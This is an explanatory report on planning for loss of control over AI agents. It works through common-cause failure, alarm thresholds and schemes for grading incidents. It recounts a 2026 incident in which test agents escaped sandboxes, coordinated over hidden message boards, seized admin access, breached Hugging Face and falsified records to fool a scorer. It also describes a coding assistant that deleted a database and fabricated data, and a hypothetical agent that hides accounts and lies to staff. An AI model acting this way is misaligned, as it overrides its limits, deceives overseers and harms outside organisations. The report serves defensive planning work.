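Suppose that the hospitals' pharmacy software misses one dangerous order in 100, and that the monitor also misses one in 100. If the two fail independently, a dangerous order gets past both once in 10,000 times (0.01 × 0.01). Now suppose that one in ten of the software's failures has a cause, such as a corrupted list of safe doses, that disables the monitor as well. The chance that both fail becomes

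0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.00109,

or about once in 920 times. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Each safeguard still looks about 99 percent reliable when tested alone, but the pair fails about 11 times as often as the simple multiplication suggests.

The same calculation shows where to spend money. If the hospitals buy a monitor that is ten times better on its own but still reads the same list of doses, both safeguards fail together about once in 990 times, barely better than before. If they keep the old monitor and halve the share of failures that have a common cause, both fail together only about once in 1,700 times.

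With AI, safeguards can fail together in new ways. In their review of Google's safety case, Barrett and colleagues point out that AI systems are more likely than human employees to make the same mistake at the same time. Ten hospitals that use copies of one model could lose their agents on the same morning, which would ruin a plan to send patients to the hospital next door. The reviewers also describe how a model used inside a company could weaken the company's defenses, deliberately or because staff relied on it too much, in ways a later model could exploit.

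A system can also become dangerous while every component behaves exactly as intended, as Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) stress in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. For example, the hospitals' agent might correctly place an urgent order while a supplier's agent correctly cancels it as a duplicate, and the ward runs out. Neither agent has a failure rate that anyone could put into the calculation. The calculation still shows how much dependence matters, but its output is not a measured probability.

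In this kind of planning, a response must not depend on anything the plan presumes has failed. Staff will use the response only after control has been lost, so its reliability under normal conditions doesn't matter. For example, a plan to revoke the agent's accounts through an administrator console contradicts itself if the presumed failure is that the agent has administrator rights. In the $100 billion example, if the response shares a cause with the failure half the time and is useless in those cases, it reduces the average loss only to $80 billion, and the break-even probability doubles to 0.25 percent.

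Planners can apply the rule by listing what they presume lost, listing what each step of the response uses, and crossing out anything that appears on both lists. They can't presume that everything has failed, since that would leave nothing to respond with. They therefore need to state what the plan still relies on, such as the telephone network or a power switch that only people can reach. Somebody then has to check that those things are independent of what is presumed lost, much like making a small safety case for the plan.

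### Could a plan make failure more likely?

A developer that expects others to contain its failures may take less care to avoid them. Economists call this moral hazard, and the earlier calculation leaves it out by holding the probability fixed. With the same invented losses and a starting probability of 1 percent, the average yearly cost changes as follows:

| | Yearly chance of failure | Average yearly cost, including the plan |
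|---|---|---|
| No plan | 1% | $1 billion |
| Plan, same care | 1% | $650 million |
| Plan, more care | 0.8% | $530 million |
| Plan, less care | 1.58% | About $1 billion |
| Plan, much less care | 2% | $1.25 billion |

The plan is no longer worth its cost if it raises the probability above about 1.58 percent, a relative increase of more than half. A smaller increase would cancel the benefit of a less effective plan. If preparation reduced the loss only from $100 billion to $90 billion, a rise from 1 percent to about 1.06 percent would be enough. The objection is therefore strongest against plans that reassure people without reducing the loss much.

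Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether protection makes people less careful. Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that American drivers responded to safer cars by driving less carefully, and that some of the resulting harm fell on pedestrians. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belt laws reduced deaths, and they found no significant evidence that drivers compensated by taking more risks. Paul Hudson and colleagues surveyed German and American households for *Moral Hazard in Natural Disaster Insurance Markets* (2017) and did not find that insurance made people prepare less.

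These results are only partly reassuring about AI. A careless driver may die in a crash, and an insured family still has to live in a flooded house. But much of the damage from an AI developer's carelessness can fall on hospitals, customers and taxpayers, so the developer has less reason of its own to stay careful.

Google's framework contains the kind of reasoning the objection is about. For models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, Google judges that stronger protection against theft is probably not worth the harm to innovation, because of "the potential for automated cyber-defense and social adaptation". The passage is about theft and misuse rather than an agent out of control, and Google may be right. But Google is still treating other people's ability to cope as a reason for a developer to put less effort into prevention.

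An AI developer could adapt the IAEA group's rule against using accident management to excuse a design flaw. The developer would decide whether to release a model as though no contingency plan existed, and then write the plan as though that decision had been wrong. This would sometimes block a release that a good plan might have justified, but nobody could use the plan as a reason to accept a weaker safety case.

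Preparation can also make a failure less likely. Hospital staff who list the agent's accounts for an emergency might find eleven when the safety case was based on four, and close seven of them that afternoon. AI companies already use what they learn from failures to improve prevention. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a long-running model produced kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to build new tests. In August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a cyber test. In both cases, OpenAI made the change only after a real failure. A planner who imagines a failure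 and asks what would have allowed it can find some of the same weaknesses before one happens.

Safety cases are also useful to contingency planners. Reviewers who try to defeat a safety case draw up routes to harm, which planners can use as scenarios. Buhl and colleagues imagine an incident team consulting the safety case after someone publishes a way around a model's safeguards, to judge whether the remaining safeguards are sufficient. During a control incident, the team would have to read the case more skeptically, because something in it has just turned out to be wrong. A good first step would be to check its stated assumptions.

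## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026?

In its cybersecurity tests, OpenAI gave AI agents hard hacking problems inside sandboxes and assumed that most of the agents could reach neither the internet nor one another. Both assumptions failed in the summer of 2026, when agents working on a test called ExploitGym got around their restrictions, exchanged messages without permission through a shared internal service, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most ran on an unreleased research model, and a smaller number ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

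Most of what outsiders know about the response comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, released on August 26, 2026. The report gives the times of many events to the minute.

### The signs before the break-in

On May 12 an agent missing a file it needed left a note in the shared service, asking any agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents found notes like this one and added their own. By May 26 some agents had reached the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using this improvised message board, as well as internet access that the rules forbade.

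On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and move around the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

Agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before that alert. Their heavy use knocked it offline late on July 4. On July 5, staff opened a security incident and found an administrator-level takeover, including an unauthorized user account. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6. The rebuild also cleared the message board, though only as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not know that the board existed or understand what the agents' messages meant.

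OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again. Later that day they set up a new message board.

### Two companies investigate one intrusion

On Saturday, July 11, agents began taking credentials from Hugging Face's servers. By Monday they had run their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

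Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an AI system that sorts its security alerts. The company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, that it had closed the entry routes, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and informed law enforcement. It said it had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

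Hugging Face knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were. It wondered whether an attacker had stripped the safeguards from a commercial model or used a freely downloadable one. A victim usually can't tell from its own logs whether anyone instructed the agents, so it has to respond the same way to a criminal attack and to a test that another company lost control of.

Hugging Face also faced a problem that few plans would have anticipated. When staff asked commercial AI models to analyze the attack, the providers' safety filters, which could not distinguish defenders from attackers, blocked the requests. Staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), on the company's own machines. It helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have such a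 model vetted and ready before an incident.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity connected to the shared service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, and took administrator control of a computing cluster.

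OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. When they called Hugging Face on July 20, it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the same account in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public on July 21.

| From | To | Delay |
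|---|---|---|
| A team notices the message board and forbidden internet access (about May 26) | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion (July 20) | About 55 days |
| Responders trace an alert to ExploitGym (June 27) | OpenAI begins shutting ExploitGym down (July 19) | 22 days, with a short pause in early July |
| Agents first take credentials from Hugging Face (July 11) | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face (July 20) | 9 days |
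| A new alert reaches OpenAI (July 19, 12:03 UTC) | Responders begin stopping the runs (17:37 UTC) | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI notifies Hugging Face (July 20) | OpenAI tells the public (July 21) | 1 day |

Almost all of the delay came before OpenAI understood what was happening. Once it did, it notified Hugging Face within a day. Switching off the tests faster on July 19 would have protected some of OpenAI's own secrets, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, where the intrusion had peaked and largely ended six days earlier.

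OpenAI was slower to disclose a related incident. In May, a swarm of its agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki for programmers, using it as another message board. Two outside researchers found the edits in late August while searching the open web for unauthorized agent activity, according to The Next Web. OpenAI officials had already known for weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story.

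### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. Three of their researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

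The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer. This corrected OpenAI's July 21 statement, which said that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions (OpenAI, 2026). The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so the attack could not have improved their results. Responders would have been wrong to assume that the agents would stop once they had the answers.

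Agents falsified part of the record of their actions in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators reviewed. These were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' written reasoning showed that they meant to deceive the scorer rather than people. The investigators could not rule out subtler falsification.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. This left out the signs in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster on July 19. The agreed questions also excluded:

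- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the security breach extended
- how training had produced the behavior
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate

OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. But the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. The investigators took no payment. They could not run the main research model, which OpenAI told them was also unavailable to its own researchers.

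The most important gap for contingency planning is that no outsider assessed the response. Hugging Face's disclosure supports some of the July dates, but the account of who saw which warning and what they decided comes from OpenAI itself. Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI had limited the scope in this way and why it had not stopped the tests when it discovered the message board.

The investigators also had far more material than they could read, with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied on AI agents to analyze them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught the model making errors and warned that they might not have noticed if it had deliberately misled them.

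METR had asked for much broader access in such cases, including the ability to run the models and search their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, argues that investigators already get access to nuclear and aviation systems whose makers also care about trade secrets, so AI companies could give them access too.

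### OpenAI's measures afterwards

Shutting down the tests took hours, but shutting down the model behind them took more than a week:

- On July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, blocked ExploitGym from running, and cut off outbound network access from the research sandboxes. OpenAI also began rebuilding the compromised cluster.
- By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the research model's family and locked its weights.
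- On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model, and of other models derived from it.
- On July 29, staff found one more version from the same family, which had seen little use, and shut it down.

The last of these steps shows why a developer needs a complete list of a model's copies before an emergency. OpenAI then quarantined the weights. It moved them to restricted storage, deleted the copies left in their original locations, and began changing the keys that protected them.

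OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). At the end of August, its largest planned run was still on hold while staff tested safeguards on smaller ones. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, had meanwhile asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million in computing power for cyber defense, ITPro reported in *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its cybersecurity models through a program for trusted defenders.

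OpenAI now also requires automated monitoring of the agents' written reasoning in tool-using tests and reinforcement learning runs, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The staff on call on June 27 had confirmed that the alert was real, so this rule would presumably have required them to pause the run if the alert had counted as severe enough. OpenAI is also writing rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

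OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible but probably optimistic, because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it improved the monitors used in its review, and a future incident may look different. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

### The dispute over what it shows

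OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. In its view, capable agents without proper safeguards can now get around technical controls, organize themselves, and take dangerous actions that no human directed.

Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, rejects this account. In an interview published by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf blamed the company for "sidelining very basic engineering practices" and argued that talk of autonomous models lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. The cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called the July statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

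Much of the evidence supports the critics on engineering. OpenAI already had tools that monitored agents' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It had turned off other safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities, but a monitor that only reads the agents' reasoning need not have lowered their scores. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. On July 19 the agents took over the cluster partly by exploiting a flaw that was already public.

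People had also set the agents' goal, which may have been unreachable for some tasks. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions told each agent to use only one specified weakness in its target and warned that it would fail if it used another method. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report does not include the exact prompt, so readers cannot check the wording. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical but joined it anyway, while a few refused. The agents also found several security flaws unknown to the software's makers, and basic precautions would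 not necessarily have stopped attacks that used them.

The break-in was a serious control incident, but not a loss of control in the strict sense, because OpenAI could stop the agents once it decided to.

Better engineering would probably have prevented this break-in or cut it short, but researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that it would be enough against more capable agents. If one of the best-funded AI developers left its monitors off during a hacking test, a hospital or a bank should assume that some of its suppliers will make similar mistakes.

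### A repair mistaken for recovery

On July 7, OpenAI had a working service, had blocked the known security flaw and had revoked the agents' credentials. Those steps might have been enough after an ordinary outage, but the company had put the same research model back to work on the same test, which included tasks the model could not solve, with access to the same kind of shared service. Rebuilding a server also could not change what the model had learned. Part of its training had taken place while the first message board existed, and OpenAI later found that some of that training had rewarded cheating.

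OpenAI had contained one route and moved straight to the recovery stage, without neutralizing the source of the problem. This is as if the hospitals had closed the agent's unauthorized account, reinstalled the login system, and put the agent back in charge of drug orders that evening without asking why it had created the account. Before a restart, someone needs to explain both the behavior and the technical fault to a person with the authority to refuse the restart.

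Removing the original model would not have been enough either. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to regain administrator access. Responders therefore have to look for what agents leave behind, including anything another agent could use.

The warnings had also reached different people. One team saw the message board in May and the on-call staff learned of it in June, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know it existed. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) attributes the missed warnings to gaps in both monitoring and governance. A shared log of unexplained agent behavior, which responders must read before closing an incident, would be an easy way to connect such reports. It would have to include behavior that seemed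 harmless at first.

Contingency plans could also require a developer's staff to check, as soon as anyone reports an intrusion by AI agents, whether the agents were the developer's own. When Hugging Face announced on July 16 that a swarm of AI agents had broken into its systems, OpenAI had known for 11 days that its own agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI's first question to Hugging Face was whether the intruders had taken OpenAI's data.

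## What should set the plan in motion?

Planners can presume that control has failed, but the people on duty can't work on that assumption every day. They need a trigger, meaning something they can observe and have agreed in advance to act on. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff correctly traced an alert to a test but let the test continue. Two weeks later, the test's agents broke into Hugging Face.

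In 2025, Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should start an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalating risks across AI companies' safety frameworks. Part of the difficulty was that experts disagreed about which abilities could lead to a loss of control and which warning signs were most useful. Detection also relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with few outside checks, and developers may be unable to monitor copies that other people have downloaded and modified. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes simulated crises in which governments similarly relied on whatever information the developer chose to share.

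Somani and colleagues wanted governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. They also recommended that developers rehearse their escalation procedures, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise the alarm. They left others to set the threshold for activating the plan. Two later proposals for grading a loss of control could help with that.

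### Grading by damage

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., Apollo Research, 2025) reviewed 130 works on AI risk and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official or expert definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of their economic cost. The playbook graded those 12 by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun).

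| Degree | Severity and persistence | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | From about $1.4 billion up to an existential catastrophe |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction | Existential catastrophe |

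The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. The same assessment used a threshold of $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so a planner could justify a much lower boundary.

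Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded and four were Strict. Because none was a Deviation, Stix and colleagues infer that writers on the subject do not use "loss of control" for the kind of AI failure that had happened by 2025. Their "Strict" category is much narrower than the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, which also covers cases where people can regain control at extreme cost.

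Persistence adds less information to the scheme than it seems to. The scenarios rarely specified how long the harm would take to interrupt, so Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both measures. A one-day blackout and a year of slow sabotage with the same cost would therefore receive the same grade, although responders would need very different plans.

### Grading by behavior

The Institute for Security and Technology borrowed its approach from Cold War intelligence analysts, who listed the preparations an enemy would make before an attack and then watched for them. An *indicator* is a behavior that analysts have decided to look for. An *indication* is documented evidence that it has occurred, in a laboratory or in real use. The institute proposed seven indicators in February 2026:

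- **Scheming:** covertly pursuing goals that the operators do not share while appearing to comply.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable people, or working with other AI systems to get around human control.
- **Deception:** systematically creating false beliefs, by misstatement or omission.
- **Self-preserving behavior:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorized resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions or outside help beyond the system's limits.
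- **Goal misgeneralization:** competently pursuing a goal that gave the right results in training but is wrong in new situations.
- **Model and behavior drift:** gradually losing safe behavior over repeated use and updates.

What analysts have seen of these behaviors, and where, determines the warning level.

| Level | What analysts have observed |
|---|---|
| 0, Baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
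| 1, Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, Medium | Several research findings on the same indicator, or isolated incidents in real use |
| 3, High | Incidents with a consistent pattern across different uses; two or more indicators in one system; and/or growing frequency, sophistication or coordination |
| 4, Severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or systems able to act outside their intended limits and undermine safety mechanisms |
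| 5, Emergency | Failed control mechanisms, including containment; corrections that do not work; harm at scale; and/or a system that has pursued misaligned goals on its own, with effects cascading through other systems |

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, one of the report's three authors, explains that the difference between Level 3 and Level 4 is whether people can still reverse what is happening, an ability that may start to break down at Level 4. The institute warns that by Level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale, and that at the highest levels responders may have too little time between detection and containment. A plan that waited for Level 4 could therefore start too late. The authors take no position on which level the world has reached.

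### One incident, two grades

In the earlier incident, the hospital agent created a new administrator account after a technician withdrew its rights. In a worse version, it also deletes the log entries that would reveal the account and tells the technician that the account belongs to the backup software. Staff discover the truth after two days, close the account and restore the logs. The hospitals postpone 40 operations, and the incident costs them $3 million.

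This is a Deviation under Apollo's scheme because its cost is less than 1/400 of the lower boundary for Bounded loss of control and staff ended the incident without great difficulty.

The incident could be Level 4 under the institute's scheme. The agent acquired permissions without authorization, deceived a person and resisted correction, which are three indicators in one case, and there was also concealment and measurable harm. But the incident was isolated, which fits Level 2, and staff reversed it, which keeps it below Level 4 by Verma's test. Meeting one group of criteria in the institute's table can be enough for a level, but the table puts widespread incidents, three indicators in one case, concealment and measurable harm in a single group for Level 4, without making clear whether all four are required. The scale is hard to apply partly because it describes the general state of AI risk,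 much as a terrorism threat level does, while some of its criteria concern a single system.

The two schemes disagree in the same way about a real case from 2025. An AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing, made up more than 4,000 user records to hide the deletion, and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Stix and colleagues call this a Deviation, while the Institute for Security and Technology found deception, self-preservation and scheming in it.

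The grades can also differ in the other direction. If a power company's agent misread a sensor and caused a one-day blackout costing $2 billion, the cost would make the event a Bounded loss of control, but apart from the harm, it might not rise above Level 2.

Behavior is a better trigger for the plan than cost, because responders can see a hidden account on the first day but may not know the cost for months. To decide how far the response should go, they also need to estimate the damage the system could still do. In the hospitals, an agent that has hidden one account might have hidden others, so the $3 million already lost is a poor guide to what would happen if staff did nothing.

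### Triggers that wait for harm

Some laws already contain triggers for reporting an incident, though not for responding to it. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, find several faults in these triggers, including that most require harm to have occurred. Under California's SB 53, they note, the escape or theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may see the weights leave but cannot see what happens on the machines that receive them.

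Gomez and colleagues would escalate three kinds of event immediately, before anyone confirms harm: an AI system helping someone toward a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, model weights leaving the developer's control, and the developer losing control of a system. They consider this justified when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when no single organization can see both the cause and the damage. Similarly, the World Health Organization requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

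A full set of eight criteria for identifying incidents that need an international response was tested on ten incidents. Five were escalated, two led to a lower-level alert and three were discarded. The only incident classed as loss of control, which involved an autonomous agent, was one of the two that led to an alert. One case is too few to show how well the criteria would work for control failures.

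A trigger also needs data that somebody holds. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, describe state-run influence campaigns that left no signal in any developer's systems and came to light only through intelligence work and journalism. For the hospitals, "the agent holds an account that is not on our list" would be a usable trigger only if someone kept the list and compared it with the login system every day.

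### How sure must responders be?

Acting before harm means sometimes acting on a false alarm. The break-even rule for paying for a plan also applies to acting on an alarm. If a measure costs *C* whether or not the alarm is real, and averts harm *H* if it is, acting is worthwhile on average when *p*, the probability that the alarm is real, meets the condition

*p* > *C*/*H*.

With invented figures for a small measure and a very large one, the thresholds are far apart:

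| Measure | Cost | Harm averted if the alarm is real | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing one agent locally | $1 million | $1 billion | 0.1% |
| National shutdown | $50 billion | $500 billion | 10% |

Now suppose that a monitor catches 99 percent of real incidents and sounds falsely in 1 percent of the checks where nothing is wrong. A real incident is present in one check out of 10,000. In a million checks, the results would be:

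| | Real incident | No incident |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 99 | 9,999 |
| Alarm stays silent | 1 | 989,901 |

Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are real. The probability of a control failure after a single alarm is therefore about 0.98 percent, even though the monitor detects 99 percent of failures and gives false alarms in only 1 percent of other cases. This probability is nearly ten times the threshold for the local pause and about a tenth of the threshold for the national shutdown.

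Staff who pause the agent at every alarm will do so about 102 times for each real incident. If each pause costs $1 million, they spend $102 million to avert $1 billion of harm, which is worthwhile, but 101 of those pauses will look like mistakes. If hospital managers reprimand the night shift after each one, staff will soon ignore the monitor. The plan should state in advance that most pauses will turn out to be unnecessary.

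Nobody knows how often such incidents occur, so the one-in-10,000 figure is an assumption, but the advice does not depend much on it. With this monitor, one alarm justifies the pause but not the shutdown for any frequency between about 1 in 99,000 and 1 in 890.

The result is more sensitive to *H*. If responders took Apollo's figure of about $550 trillion for human extinction as the harm averted, a $50 billion shutdown would be justified at a probability of only 0.009 percent. That is slightly lower than the assumed frequency of real incidents, so the formula would justify shutting the country down before any alarm. The error is multiplying the worst possible harm by the probability of any incident. If one real incident in 1,000 would end in extinction without a shutdown, an alarm implies a 0.001 percent chance of that outcome, which is below the 0.009 percent threshold. Responders would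 still have to add the value of averting lesser disasters, and the one in 1,000 would be a guess.

If a shutdown averted only half of the $500 billion, it would need twice the probability, or 20 percent, to be justified. A pause may avert none of it if a second, unlisted account stays active.

### Pause first, then check

Suppose that after the first alarm, someone checks the evidence with a different method that is equally accurate and whose errors are independent of the first method's. If the second check finds an incident, the probability of one rises from 0.98 percent to about 49.5 percent, well above the threshold for the shutdown. If it finds nothing, the probability falls to about 0.01 percent, and staff can end the pause.

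The second check can be less accurate than the first. If it recognizes 99 percent of real incidents, it can wrongly confirm nearly 9 percent of the false alarms and still raise the probability of a real incident to 10 percent. A pharmacist comparing the drug cupboard with the agent's orders might be that accurate.

But a common cause can defeat two checks just as it can defeat two safeguards. If half of the false alarms come from a corrupted log that also fools the second check, the probability that an alarm is real after two positive results is only about 1.9 percent. An agent can also produce a false all-clear by altering the evidence, as some of OpenAI's agents did on a small scale when they falsified records of their own actions. The second check should therefore use something the agent can't change, such as the cupboard, a log on a separate machine or a telephone call to the patient's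 ward.

Checking takes time, and a real incident may get worse in the meantime. In this example, it is still right to delay the shutdown after one alarm. Even if the delay made the shutdown useless, the average loss from waiting would be 0.98 percent of $500 billion, or $4.9 billion, while shutting down would certainly cost $50 billion. The local pause makes waiting safer by limiting what the agent can do while people investigate.

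The plan should start with cheap, reversible steps such as a pause, which costs money only while it lasts and which staff can end when they learn more. The person on duty should be able to order a pause after a single alarm, without permission, but a measure that harms many people should wait for confirmation from a separate source. The exception is when the cheap step would alert an agent that can copy itself elsewhere. A weak first move could then make things worse, so responders may need to prepare several disconnections and carry them out together.

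### When there is no moment of loss

So far each trigger has depended on an event, such as a hidden account or an alarm. Control could also pass to AI systems gradually, through many small decisions that each seemed sensible. The Institute for Security and Technology considers gradual loss more likely than sudden loss. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" because people may be unable to say when it happened, but they leave the gradual disempowerment of humanity out of their scheme as too uncertain. Gruetzemacher includes it as a form of accidental loss of control, distinct from cases where an AI system deliberately works against people.

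*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) describes three ways humans could lose agency. People may lose their place in decisions, AI systems may gain a say in them, or AI systems may control which options people see. The model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A "decisive coalition" is a set of participants who can settle the outcome together, and it is "minimal" if removing any one member would end that power.

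Imagine that five managers allocate the hospitals' beds by majority vote. Any three of them form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions, all human. The hospitals then give some of the seats to AI agents:

| Seats held by AI agents | Minimal coalitions | All human | Mixed | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

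Once agents hold the third seat, they can decide without any person, and no decision can pass without at least one of them. Nobody has broken a rule, and each replacement may have improved the allocation of beds. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution, size and composition of these coalitions over time. Their model ends with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice.

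Counting how many management positions AI holds would miss the third route. If all five managers are human but an AI agent shows them only three of 40 possible plans, they may never learn what it left out. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests also watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles.

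These trends are hard to turn into a trigger. If managers override 12 percent of an agent's recommendations one year and 1 percent the next, the agent may have improved or the managers may have stopped reading the recommendations. Gomez and colleagues describe a related problem with "standing conditions", harms that continue at a low level across a large population. A trigger that responds to any harm would always be on, and one that requires a distinct event would never fire. They suggest borrowing from banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance, and treating an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm as the useful signal.

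Planners have to decide in advance how much gradual loss of control to tolerate. If overrides fell by 2 percent a month, no month would look abnormal next to the one before, but after three years the rate would have halved. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes decisions, and regular assessments of whether an organization could restore human decision-making. Falling below a minimum or failing an assessment could trigger the plan. Four times a year, the hospitals could run one ward for a shift without the agent, and separately give managers a set of recommendations, some of them known to be bad. If the ward could not cope, or the managers approved too many of the bad recommendations, the hospitals would have to reduce the agent's role until staff passed again.

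Such a trigger would lead the hospitals to retrain staff and reduce the agent's role rather than start an emergency response, and it would not prove that control had been lost. It would also have to come early. Boudreaux expects that people who depend on AI systems will lose the skills they would need to take decisions back, and that those systems will become hard to remove. After one failed drill, the hospitals could still ask the nurses who remember the paper system to teach the others.

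## What should AI developers and other organisations have ready?

A developer whose agents are breaking out of a test may have only minutes to respond, so most of what it needs has to exist already. On October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for this situation. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had said that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organizations. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred.

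| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organization and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Validating and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analyzing evidence; 6. Mitigating and shutting down the activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work |
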